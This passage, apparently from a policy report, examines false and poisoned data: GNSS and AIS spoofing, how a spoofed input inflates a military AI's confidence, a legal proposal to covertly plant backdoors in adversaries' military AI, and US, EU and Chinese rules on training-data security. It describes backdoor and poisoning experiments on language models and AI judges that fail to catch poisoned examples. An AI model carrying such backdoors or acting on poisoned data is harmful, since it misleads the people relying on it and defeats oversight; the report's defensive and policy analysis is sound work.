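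Some false position data are easy to recognize, such as signals that place dozens of ships at a single point. In March 2026, *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reported a less obvious pattern near the United Arab Emirates, where ships appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts still recognized the data as false because ships don't normally move like that, but a more careful forgery might have gone undetected.

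### Ships, aircraft and the cost to trade

Most figures for shipping come from Windward, a company that sells ship tracking and counts jamming and spoofing together. According to Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat*, interference affected 11,600 ships worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 6,700 in the fourth. After the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, interference affected nearly 1,100 ships in the Gulf within 24 hours, and Windward counted more than 1,650 on 7 March. Windward also recorded 978,000 "events" in the first quarter, but each ship can account for many events, so the ship counts are more informative.

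It is hard to say what this interference cost, and nobody seems to have published a total. Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell by 97% in March 2026, but Windward attributes the fall to the war and Iran's closure of the strait. The effect is clearer in Qatar, which halted maritime navigation for two days in October 2025 because of GPS disruption. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backup navigation systems, writes in *Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up* (2026) that interference has caused collisions, fires and groundings. It knows of only one insurer that has acted, Norway's DNK, which gives a discount to ships with a backup positioning service.

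The officials measuring the disruption also depended on AIS. An advisory from JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, listed just three tanker transits through the strait between 8 and 14 March, but warned that the count might miss ships that had switched off AIS or whose navigation signals had failed.

Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported that Russian jamming and spoofing had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025). In April, this interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region. IATA recorded 57.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights worldwide in 2025, about twice the 2021 rate, but these figures do not include spoofing.

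Spoofing figures are much less certain. RNTF's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites a count by the EU's aviation safety agency of about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during the approach to landing. It also cites an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher. Slides from ICAO (2026), the UN's aviation agency, also suggest heavy under-reporting. Pilots reported only 2.6% to 8.1% of the interference that monitoring detected, so the detected total was 12 to 38 times the reported one. RTÉ reports that more than 700 flights in the Gulf had experienced suspected spoofing by March 2026.

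A false position can trigger an aircraft's "pull up" warning when there is no high ground nearby. IATA found that receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover. A crew that hears several false alarms may be slower to respond to a real one.

IATA names militaries as the main source of serious deliberate interference with civil aviation. Much of the harm to civilians is a side effect. Windward says that Russia jams signals at all its oil export ports to keep drones away, and that this affected about 750 ships near two eastern ports in a single quarter. According to the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), the laboratory's Todd Humphreys thinks some Russian interference is offensive, particularly when it comes from places far from the front. The states that transmit the signals have military reasons to continue, and some have ignored requests from ICAO.

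### One false input among true ones

A navigator would recognize an error if a chart showed the ship in the middle of a desert, but software that accepts the position as fact will act on it. During the Iran war, false positions placed ships at Iranian ports, and Windward reports that such errors set off sanctions alerts at banks, insurers and charterers. Their staff then had to work out which alerts were real.

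Military decision support systems combine many kinds of data. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a system that takes in intercepted enemy communications, satellite images and social media posts by local people. It gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst then picks a target and asks the system for ways to strike it.

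A simple calculation shows how a false input can disappear into such a list. Suppose a system is estimating whether a cargo ship carries weapons, and starts from a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Radar shows a ship of the right size, and an intercepted call mentions a delivery that day. Both observations are true, and each is three times as likely if the ship carries weapons as if it doesn't. Together they raise the estimate to 50%. Then a spoofed track shows the ship leaving an enemy naval base, which the software treats as 20 times as likely for a ship with weapons:

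odds = (1/9) × 3 × 3 × 20 = 20 to 1, or about 95%

The officer sees 95% confidence and three sources, two of which are genuine. If the software accounted for frequent spoofing in the area by reducing the last factor from 20 to 2, confidence would be 67%.

The error grows if the software counts copies of one signal as separate evidence. A ship's AIS broadcast, a port's traffic display and a commercial tracking service may all repeat the position from one spoofed receiver. Similarly, the three apparent sources for the 2025 tariff story all went back to one headline. CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth* describes a similar hypothetical case in diplomacy, in which several streams of evidence indicate that an enemy has broken a ceasefire, but the evidence may be fake.

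An analyst can check the system's answer, but Hershkovitz points out that people and AI systems increasingly draw on the same public sources, so both may rely on the same false information. The analyst also sees only what the system displays. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that algorithms now determine which signals and targets a commander sees before human judgement begins. False data that hide a target may therefore be harder to catch than false data that create one, because nobody reviews a target missing from the list.

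### Data as a military target

The US military has been developing Project Maven, its best-known AI programme, since 2017 (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). The resulting Maven Smart System helps to identify targets and plan strikes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a finding that 20 people using the system performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

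In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that relying on AI to analyze large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They note that Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

When military systems use civilian data, attempts to deceive those systems can also affect civilians. If a targeting system uses social media posts from a town near the front, an enemy has a reason to fake such posts, and the townspeople will read the fakes too. An enemy has the same reason to falsify commercial ship tracks and satellite images that military systems use. A civilian company's data may therefore be attacked because of a military customer the company doesn't know about.

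US military writers have begun to treat disrupting an adversary's use of data as a goal for their own forces. *From Data to Victory*, an article in Joint Force Quarterly, urges the armed forces to seek "analytic superiority", which it defines as an advantage in collecting data and building models while degrading or denying an adversary's ability to do so.

False operational data in war is well documented, as the Gulf figures show, but there is hardly any evidence of poisoned military training data. In Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* (2024), the chief, Jennifer Swanson, said she did not think the Army's data were poisoned at the time. A July 2026 Breaking Defense opinion piece still called it unclear whether the Pentagon had encountered data poisoning in its own systems. An enemy would also find military training data harder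 to reach than the public web, although Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Maven reportedly includes Anthropic's commercial model Claude. Contamination of a commercial model's training data could thus affect a targeting system without anyone touching a military dataset.

### A proposal to poison adversaries' AI

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI so that, for example, a drone fails to recognize American vehicles. Its author, the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti, writes in a personal capacity.

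Conti's legal case rests on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. It allows covert action, meaning operations to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role, if the president formally approves them and notifies Congress. Conti argues that poisoning fits this definition. He concludes that the work could begin in peacetime, because a Defense Department manual lets the department's intelligence agencies gain access to foreign military technology with proper authority, and military doctrine allows secret preparation for a possible conflict. As a precedent for sharing the work between agencies, he cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden, an intelligence operation with heavy military support.

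Conti would also apply three principles from the law of armed conflict, although he says they do not legally bind such operations in peacetime. Distinction means that the poison should affect only military systems. Proportionality means that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain, so planners should use backdoors that activate only in defined military situations. Necessity means that the operation must offer a concrete advantage. On this last point, Conti claims only that poisoning may make misidentification more likely.

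This account reasonably explains who could authorize an operation, but it is weaker on whether the effects would be lawful. The manual doesn't mention poisoning, and the bin Laden raid had one physical target at a known address. The poisoned data would be planted in peacetime to take effect in a war, when the three principles become binding. By then the Americans could no longer adjust it.

Conti concedes several of the practical objections. One is retaliation, because the United States relies heavily on open, commercial and foreign datasets that an adversary could poison in return. Spill-over is also likely, since poisoned pictures of military vehicles on a public site would reach any developer who collected them, including American companies and allied forces. Conti considers an engineer inside the adversary's own programme the most effective way to deliver the poison, and this would keep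 it out of public data, but he also calls it the hardest and riskiest option. If the operation were discovered, foreign researchers everywhere could come under suspicion.

The danger to civilians is harder to control. A weapon that no longer recognizes a tank may fire at a bus. Conti wants narrow triggers to prevent this, but the backdoors in published experiments involved simple behaviours and often produced uneven results, so nobody can promise such precision in a weapon they have never tested. He also sees a benefit if the adversary keeps using a degraded system, but that is when civilians would be in most danger. The adversary could then blame Washington for the deaths and would be partly right.

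Conti hopes that adversaries who distrust their AI will return to slower human decisions, but that distrust might also make them misread events. The Atlantic Council and the office of NATO's chief scientist warn in a study that the speed and opacity of AI systems leave more room for error and miscalculation. A government that suspects its warning system has been poisoned could dismiss a real alarm or mistake an ordinary malfunction for the start of an attack.

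### How people respond to wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers handle wrong advice, although no attacker had corrupted the advice. In May 2025, they gave 236 West Point cadets seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from what they were told was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, others that testing was still under way. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries.

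On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The trial totals include trials with correct advice. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than trust. That figure is probably misleading, because it counts everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was correct, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people who already agreed with the advice. Distrust can still be deadly, as in the paper's example of the *USS Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct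 information from the ship's combat system.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). This is sensible if the adviser really was well tested, but even a well-tested system can receive false data. The cadets could also check the advice against a picture, while an officer looking at a combined estimate from dozens of sources has no such simple check. The experiment therefore probably understates how often officers would accept wrong advice in the field.

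In a second experiment, reported in *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026), researchers spoofed the position of a simulated ship while 61 qualified seafarers steered it through the Istanbul Strait. Those who had been briefed on cyberattacks relied less on the main electronic display, checked other instruments more and completed more safe passages than those given a routine briefing. Real crews may be less alert weeks after such a briefing. In a Royal Institute of Navigation survey of 271 people, cited by Learn Marine, 79% had experienced interference and 27% were not confident that their systems made spoofing easy to detect.

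### Independent sensors, stated confidence and exercises

The most direct safeguard is a second measurement that does not depend on the same signal. IATA tells crews to compare their satellite position with ground radio beacons, air traffic control and inertial navigation, which tracks an aircraft's movements from on-board sensors. UK P&I Club's *GNSS disruption at sea*, from a ship insurer, recommends frequent position checks and regular drills without satellite navigation. To track other ships, Windward recommends satellite radar and camera images and detection of ships' radio emissions. Windward sells such a service, but the principle is sound because a false AIS message does not make a ship appear in a radar image. Receivers that use several satellite systems are a weaker remedy, because strong interference can cover all their frequencies.

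Independent sensors help a decision system only if the software compares their readings before combining them. In the cargo ship example, if a satellite image shows no ship at the naval base, the system should discard the track rather than just lower the score slightly. The officer would also learn more from a note that the estimate falls from 95% to 50% without the track than from the 95% alone.

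Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to change the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which does not cover systems that only advise. They propose making one named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI targeting, requiring people to review every AI-generated target carefully, and keeping readable records of the system's reasoning. They also call for more testing under realistic time pressure. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, would judge people, data, models and institutions together by whether they support sound reasoning under uncertainty, since testing the model alone would miss a corrupted feed or a misleading display.

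Hershkovitz recommends exercises in which analysts and decision-makers receive AI output that is plausible but unreliable. These would work best if participants did not know whether any output was false, or which, because commanders in a war won't know either. The exercises would also show how long proper checking takes. Twenty people doing the work of 2,000 cannot examine every source behind thousands of targets, so a military that wants real human review will need to add staff or approve strikes more slowly.

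## The 2025 AI data security guidance from four countries

In May 2025, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with the national cybersecurity centres of the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. It gives voluntary advice on protecting data from collection onwards. Pilots, officers and traders who check for false data usually do so later, after the data have reached their systems. The guidance is for organizations that use AI in their daily work, particularly government departments, defence contractors and companies that run critical infrastructure such as power grids.

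### Supply chain, tampering and drift

The agencies group the dangers under three headings: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift.

The supply chain is a risk because many organizations train on data that someone else collected. The data may be wrong when they arrive, or someone may alter them later in storage. The agencies tell buyers to inspect a dataset before taking it in, digitally sign it on arrival, record every later change, and ask the supplier for a formal certificate. Buyers of a finished model should get similar assurances about the data behind it. The supplier's certificate covers only *known* compromised data, so a supplier could honestly sign one without knowing that its collection contained 250 poisoned documents.

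The agencies' category of maliciously modified data covers poisoning and deliberate falsehoods, along with unintentional faults such as missing descriptions, unrepresentative samples and duplicates. They recommend using software to remove statistically unusual examples before training, and combining the outputs of different models by consensus, so that the other models' outputs override those of a poisoned one. They also suggest adding clean data until the model "forgets" the poison.

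The 250-document experiment later that year weakened the case for that last suggestion, because extra clean text did not prevent the backdoor. The agencies had said that extra data help only against small numbers of poisoned examples, but 250 is a small number. Removing unusual examples would catch gibberish, but probably not the routine-looking technical texts that worked best in the 2026 backdoor experiment. Consensus among models helps only if they were trained on different data, and most large language models were trained partly on Common Crawl.

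Data drift is a gradual change in incoming data that makes them less like the data a model was trained on. An antivirus program may encounter a new type of malware, or a merger may change which files employees open, causing a security system to flag normal work as an attack. The agencies advise operators to compare the statistics of incoming data with those of the training data, monitor the model's accuracy, and retrain it regularly. If a bank trained its fraud detector when 2% of payments went abroad, and the share has since gradually risen to 9%, the detector probably needs retraining.

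Retraining also gives an attacker another chance to add poisoned data. The NSA guidance therefore recommends that operators retest a model whenever they add new data or user feedback, and that they protect those additions as carefully as the original training set. It also offers a rule of thumb that drift is gradual and attacks are abrupt, but this would not help much against an attacker who works slowly, as the researchers who took over a yacht's navigation did.

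### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

The agencies also list ten general practices. Several, such as encryption and secure deletion, mainly keep data secret. Hashes, digital signatures and provenance records do the most to protect its integrity.

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that an attacker can't easily alter a file without changing the result. A crude checksum might add up the digits in a file, which would miss a change in a dose from 5 milligrams to 50, because both add up to 5. With a cryptographic hash, changing one character anywhere in the file alters about half the bits in the result. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which allows about 10^77 different results. Two files could in principle share a hash, but no one has published a method for finding such a pair.

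However, an intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash next to it. A digital signature prevents this. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. RSA, an older method, shows the principle with small numbers. Suppose the signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3, keeps the number 7 secret, and wants to sign a file whose hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder is the signature:

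4^7 = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

The recipient raises the signature, 16, to the power of 3 and divides by 33:

16^3 = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

The remainder, 4, matches the file's hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the file, its hash might be 5 and the check would fail. To sign the altered file, they would need the secret number. Anyone can work out the secret from the factors of a number as small as 33, which are 3 and 11. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which are far too hard for ordinary computers to factor. A large quantum computer could factor them, so the agencies recommend newer signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. They also advise using a certificate authority, a trusted organization that confirms who owns a key.

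A provenance record lists where data came from and what each person did to it. The agencies want the record to be append-only, which means people can add entries but can't change old ones. One way to do this is to include the hash of each entry in the next. If someone rewrites the third entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry too, and anyone who had kept a copy of the latest hash would notice.

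### From collector to vendor to developer

Suppose a developer is training a model to inspect power lines for a grid company. A collector photographs 100,000 insulators on power lines and labels each one sound or cracked. The collector hashes every photograph with its label, signs the list of hashes and starts a provenance record. A vendor buys the set, checks the signature and hashes, drops 2,000 blurred pictures, corrects 300 labels and crops the rest to size. Cropping changes a picture's hash, so the vendor saves the new versions as new entries, notes what it did, and signs the remaining 98,000. The developer checks the vendor's signature on delivery and again on the day training begins. The agencies advise the developer to abort the training and audit the whole database if the second check fails.

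If an intruder on the vendor's server relabels 500 cracked insulators as sound after the vendor has signed, the hashes won't match and the developer will find the change at once. If one of the vendor's employees relabels them before the vendor signs, the signature will be valid. The developer can still find the change by comparing the vendor's labels with the collector's, but only if the vendor shares the original set, which it may not want to do.

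Suppose someone bribes one of the collector's staff to label 500 cracked insulators as sound. The collector signs the false labels in good faith. Every hash matches and every signature is valid all the way to the developer, whose model learns to overlook some cracks. The signatures prove that nobody has changed the labels since the collector signed them, but the labels were already wrong. The NSA guidance acknowledges a similar limit of content credentials, which are signed notes on the origin and editing of a picture or other file. They give context but can't show that the content is true.

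The collector was in the best position to prevent this, by having a second person inspect a random sample of the labels. If 500 of 100,000 labels were false, checking 1,000 would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 50 were false, the chance would be about 39%. After the grid company noticed missed cracks, investigators could use the signatures to identify whose labels to recheck.

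### Web pages that nobody signs

The first owner of the insulator photographs can sign them, but web pages are unsigned. The agencies' advice gets weaker as control over the data gets looser. For lists of image addresses and for Wikipedia, the agencies repeat the remedies that Carlini and colleagues proposed, such as hashes and delayed snapshots, but warn that reviewers may miss subtle changes to an article.

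The guidance acknowledges that crawled web pages have no trusted editor and no original version to hash. A page can change completely between two visits for legitimate reasons. A developer can still hash each page when downloading it, but the hash would not reveal any poisoning that happened before the download.

The agencies suggest relying on consensus instead. A developer might, for example, accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would defeat someone who bought a single expired domain, but not the Pravda network, whose many sites copy the same material. It would also reject a true report that only one local newspaper published. Counting independent owners rather than websites would work better, if developers could identify the owners.

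The agencies also advise organizations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use such data until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists. A hospital training a small model on its own records could follow this advice, but most organizations start from a commercial language model that its developer has already trained on web-crawled data. The agencies want those developers to describe their filters and provide evidence that they work, but call it impractical to prescribe methods, because filtering at this scale is "a best-effort endeavor". For the largest source of training data, the advice therefore mostly amounts to choosing a developer you trust. Nobody had a much better approach in 2025, and later tests of filters have not led to one.

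### Data that change by the hour

A trading program can't wait for a supplier to certify each headline, but a computer can sign a short message in a fraction of a second. If the Associated Press had signed its headlines in 2013 and trading programs had checked the signatures, hackers who controlled only its Twitter account could not have fooled the programs. But signatures would not have stopped the false tariff story of 2025, because Reuters published it in its own name.

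Position signals have the same problem. If ships signed their AIS broadcasts, a person with a transmitter could no longer fake the presence of a ship. But a real ship whose receiver had accepted a counterfeit satellite signal would still sign and broadcast a false position.

For operational data, the NSA guidance relies heavily on monitoring a system's inputs and outputs. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof in support of continuous monitoring and updating, which extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Monitoring suits faults that build up over weeks. The 2013 tweet did its damage within minutes, so an operator would also need fixed limits that apply before anyone knows what is wrong.

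### What ordinary security covers

Some of these problems are much older than AI. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council report, Sherman (2025) tries to identify which ones existing security practice already handles. He divides the supply chain into seven components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, model weights, and two kinds of software that carry data to and from models. He then examines the risks according to whether the data are being stored, moved or processed, who might attack them, and who supplied them.

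Sherman found that many of the risks to AI data are the same as for any other valuable data. Access controls, encryption and monitoring can stop an intruder from copying a model's weights or editing a stored dataset, and established standards describe how to use them. Sherman worries that treating AI data as entirely new leads people to overlook these protections. He also thinks policymakers tend to focus on one component at a time, such as training data a few years ago and model weights more recently. This makes it easy to forget other components such as testing data, though false test data could help a bad model pass its evaluation.

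Sherman makes two exceptions, for poisoned training data and for backdoors. Access controls and encryption don't help when developers collect the poisoned data themselves. He says developers need new ways to filter out poisoned examples and test how models behave, but he can only point to emerging research. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiment, even AI judges that were told about the attack missed nearly all the poisoned examples, which suggests that filtering will be hard.

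His distinction between old and new risks is convincing for data with an identifiable supplier. He recommends that organizations "Know Your Supplier" by checking the security of everyone who provides them with data, software or models. A developer could check the vendor of the insulator photographs this way, but not the owners of all the sites in a web crawl.

Sherman leaves out AI agents for simplicity. This is now a large gap, because agents act on text from strangers. His general finding may still hold for them, since the best protections against poisoned documents, such as restricted permissions, are fairly ordinary.

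### Voluntary standards in the United States

NIST has been turning this kind of advice into more detailed standards, all of them voluntary and still in draft. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). According to the National Law Review, the profile recommends that organizations verify the provenance and integrity of training and input data as rigorously as they verify software and hardware. It also recommends that they keep inventories of their datasets and maps of how data move through their systems. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026.

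A second project adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI, including training and test data. NIST says organizations may use "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as they like. It had hoped to publish the first public draft in early fiscal 2026, or about the end of 2025. When NIST updated the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, in October 2026, the page still listed only an outline from January. The new name comes from a September 2026 executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order did not change what the project covers.

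In November 2026, NIST also released a draft by Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which defines terms for attacks on AI, including data poisoning, and describes defences. NIST (2026) says the draft concentrates on agents, so it usefully adds to the 2025 guidance and Sherman's report. The public comment period closes on 18 December.

### Defence law and executive orders

The European Union and China have binding rules on training data, but the closest US equivalent applies only to defence. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence act that became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover "data poisoning risks" in the supply chain, and the law's definition of an AI system includes the data used to develop it. The department must then change its purchasing rules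 to require contractors to comply.

This could matter well beyond the military. A company that sells the same model to the Pentagon and to banks would probably not train a separate version for each, so stricter checks for one customer would protect the others. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, expects it to give vendors a commercial reason to build in security from the start. But the law sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update to Congress after 180 days, and it requires the department to weigh better security against slower AI development.

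A neighbouring provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), gave the department until mid-June 2026 to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems, and until 31 August to report to Congress on its current practices and their gaps. The department does not seem to have published either document. The section's list of threats includes prompt injection and supply chain attacks but does not name data poisoning.

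The contractor rules also depend on a programme that the Pentagon has partly halted. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the department is supposed to build the AI framework into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for checking how contractors protect sensitive government data. In July 2026, the Pentagon halted the phase that would have required outside certification and began a 60-day review, as Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. By late October, officials had outlined possible reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Contractors still have to assess themselves, but self-assessment is a poor check for data poisoning because a contractor that can't detect poisoned data will report in good faith that it has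 none.

The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), affects data only indirectly. It directs agencies to strengthen the defences of government computers and sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, both of which make it harder for intruders to tamper with stored datasets. It does not address poisoned training data. Its voluntary scheme for early government access to powerful models selects them by their hacking ability, so a model could go through it without anyone checking its training data. The order also directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but this does not cover someone who poisons training data by posting false text on their own website.

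An order from November 2025 came closer to the agencies' advice. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* reports that the order gave the Energy Department 120 days to catalogue datasets suitable for AI research and develop systems to track their provenance. This tracking should work well because scientific datasets usually have a known owner who can sign them. An amendment for the next defence act, in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, would have the Army spend three years testing automated tools that protect the data in its AI systems.

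Nobody seems to have counted how many organizations follow the 2025 guidance, and the few available signs are discouraging. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* attributes the CMMC halt partly to contractors' difficulty in meeting existing standards for ordinary security. Publishing hashes takes very little work, yet Carlini and colleagues found that some newer image datasets still lacked them. Buyers can push for change without waiting for Congress or the Pentagon. For example, a grid company could refuse any inspection model whose developer can't produce the signatures and the collector's original labels.

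## Binding rules on training data in the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of some AI systems to guard against data poisoning, and China's national standards limit how much bad content training data may contain. Both go further than the voluntary US and allied guidance. But the main European duties do not apply yet, and the Chinese limits mostly concern content that the government forbids rather than tampering.

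### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Reed Smith lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control among the uses covered. AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts can also be high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, narrowed the term "safety component" to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A model that detects dangerous cracks in power line insulators would probably still count, but one that only makes repair schedules cheaper probably would not.

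The European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text on data quality, requires datasets to suit the system's purpose and represent the people it will affect reasonably well. They must also be as accurate and complete as the developer can make them. The developer has to manage how it collects, labels and cleans the data, track their origin, and look for gaps and for biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination.

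Article 10 does not mention tampering. If someone bribed a worker to mislabel 500 of 100,000 insulator photographs, the legal question would be whether the developer had checked the labels carefully enough. A developer that had taken reasonable care could comply with the article and still sell a model that fails to detect cracks.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, addresses data poisoning. It requires developers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or the pretrained components they build on. They must also make the system resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities. That wording clearly covers an intruder who edits a stored dataset. It less clearly covers someone who posts false text on their own website for a crawler to collect, because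 doing so requires no authorization.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the equivalent rules for general-purpose models. The law's requirement for an "appropriate" level of security is hard to apply to backdoors, because nobody yet knows how to detect a well-made one reliably. A court would therefore have little to measure a developer against.

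### Who has to show compliance

The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own quality controls and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system complies, and puts the CE mark on it. An independent body must examine AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Regulators can later demand the documentation and the datasets.

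Self-assessment has the same weakness here as in US defence contracting, since a company that cannot detect poisoned data will declare in good faith that it has none. The problem is worse when the company did not train the underlying model. For example, a firm that builds a recruitment tool by adding 20,000 past job applications to a commercial language model can inspect the applications, but it has no access to the billions of web pages in the pretraining data. Under Article 15, the firm is still expected to deal with poisoned pretrained components. The Act obliges suppliers to give such a firm the information it needs, and the July 2026 amendment added fines for those that don't, but a supplier cannot disclose poisoning it doesn't know about.

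### General-purpose models

Models that can do many tasks, including the language models behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Their developers must document how they trained the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request, must describe where the data came from and how the developer filtered them and identified unsuitable sources. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them against attack, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from intruders.

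These measures fall short of the duty in Article 10. Developers must describe their pretraining data, but they do not have to show that the data are accurate or free of tampering.

The public summary could still help outsiders spot large propaganda sites. The Commission's template asks developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they collected, by amount of content. A propaganda site with tens of thousands of pages might well appear on that list, but the list would not show a few hundred poisoned comments scattered across ordinary blogs.

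The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, matters that the EU's treaties reserve to its member states. It therefore does not cover a targeting system fed with false ship positions, although it may cover a commercial model inside that system.

### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties, including Articles 10 and 15, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment that postponed them took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

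The official reason for the postponement is that the means of complying were not ready. The EU had planned technical standards that would turn phrases like "appropriate level" into specific tests, and a company that followed them would be presumed to comply. Both the standards and the appointment of national regulators were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, describes the same delays. They are a fair argument for postponement, since it makes little sense to fine companies for failing tests that do not yet exist.

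The exemption for older systems is harder to defend. A high-risk system already on the market by the new date does not have to comply unless its maker significantly changes the design. Selling one unit before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030, but others can keep it indefinitely. Retraining on new data may or may not count as changing a system's design. If it doesn't, a company could keep retraining an exempt system on new data for years without having to meet Article 10.

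Older laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply, as do the AI Act's bans, transparency rules and duties for general-purpose models. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, warns its members not to read the postponement as a general slowdown, because the AI Office gained its full powers to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026.

### The warning from China's security ministry

China's best-known warning about contaminated data came from an intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, which published an article on the messaging service WeChat on 5 August 2025 about false, invented and biased material in AI training data. Zou (2025), in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, reports that the ministry called this a danger to economic development and national security, with possible harms such as market manipulation, public panic and wrong medical diagnoses.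 The ministry also warned of "recursive pollution", in which one model's false output becomes training data for the next. It called for stricter supervision of data sources, risk assessments and systematic data cleaning.

The ministry said that when 0.01% of the training text is false, harmful output rises by 11.2%. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, also reports a 7.2% rise when 0.001% of the text is false. Both reports attribute the numbers only to "research".

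The ministry's figures probably come from the medical poisoning study that NYU Langone describes, which also tested 0.001% false text. A news report on that study gave the total share of harmful answers as about 7%, which the ministry or the newspapers may have mistaken for an increase. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, gives the increase as 4.8%. Because the study's targets were so narrow, it also provides little evidence of how 0.01% of ordinary falsehoods would affect a general chatbot.

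Other figures in the coverage are no better documented. Zhang Xi, a professor of cyberspace security in Beijing, told Zou about a study in which 5,000 fake medical records raised misdiagnosis rates by 73%, and a test in which three altered video frames made driverless cars collide 92% of the time. He did not name either study. Science and Technology Daily states that there is already more AI-generated than human-made content online, but a year later researchers found AI-written or AI-edited text on only about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl.

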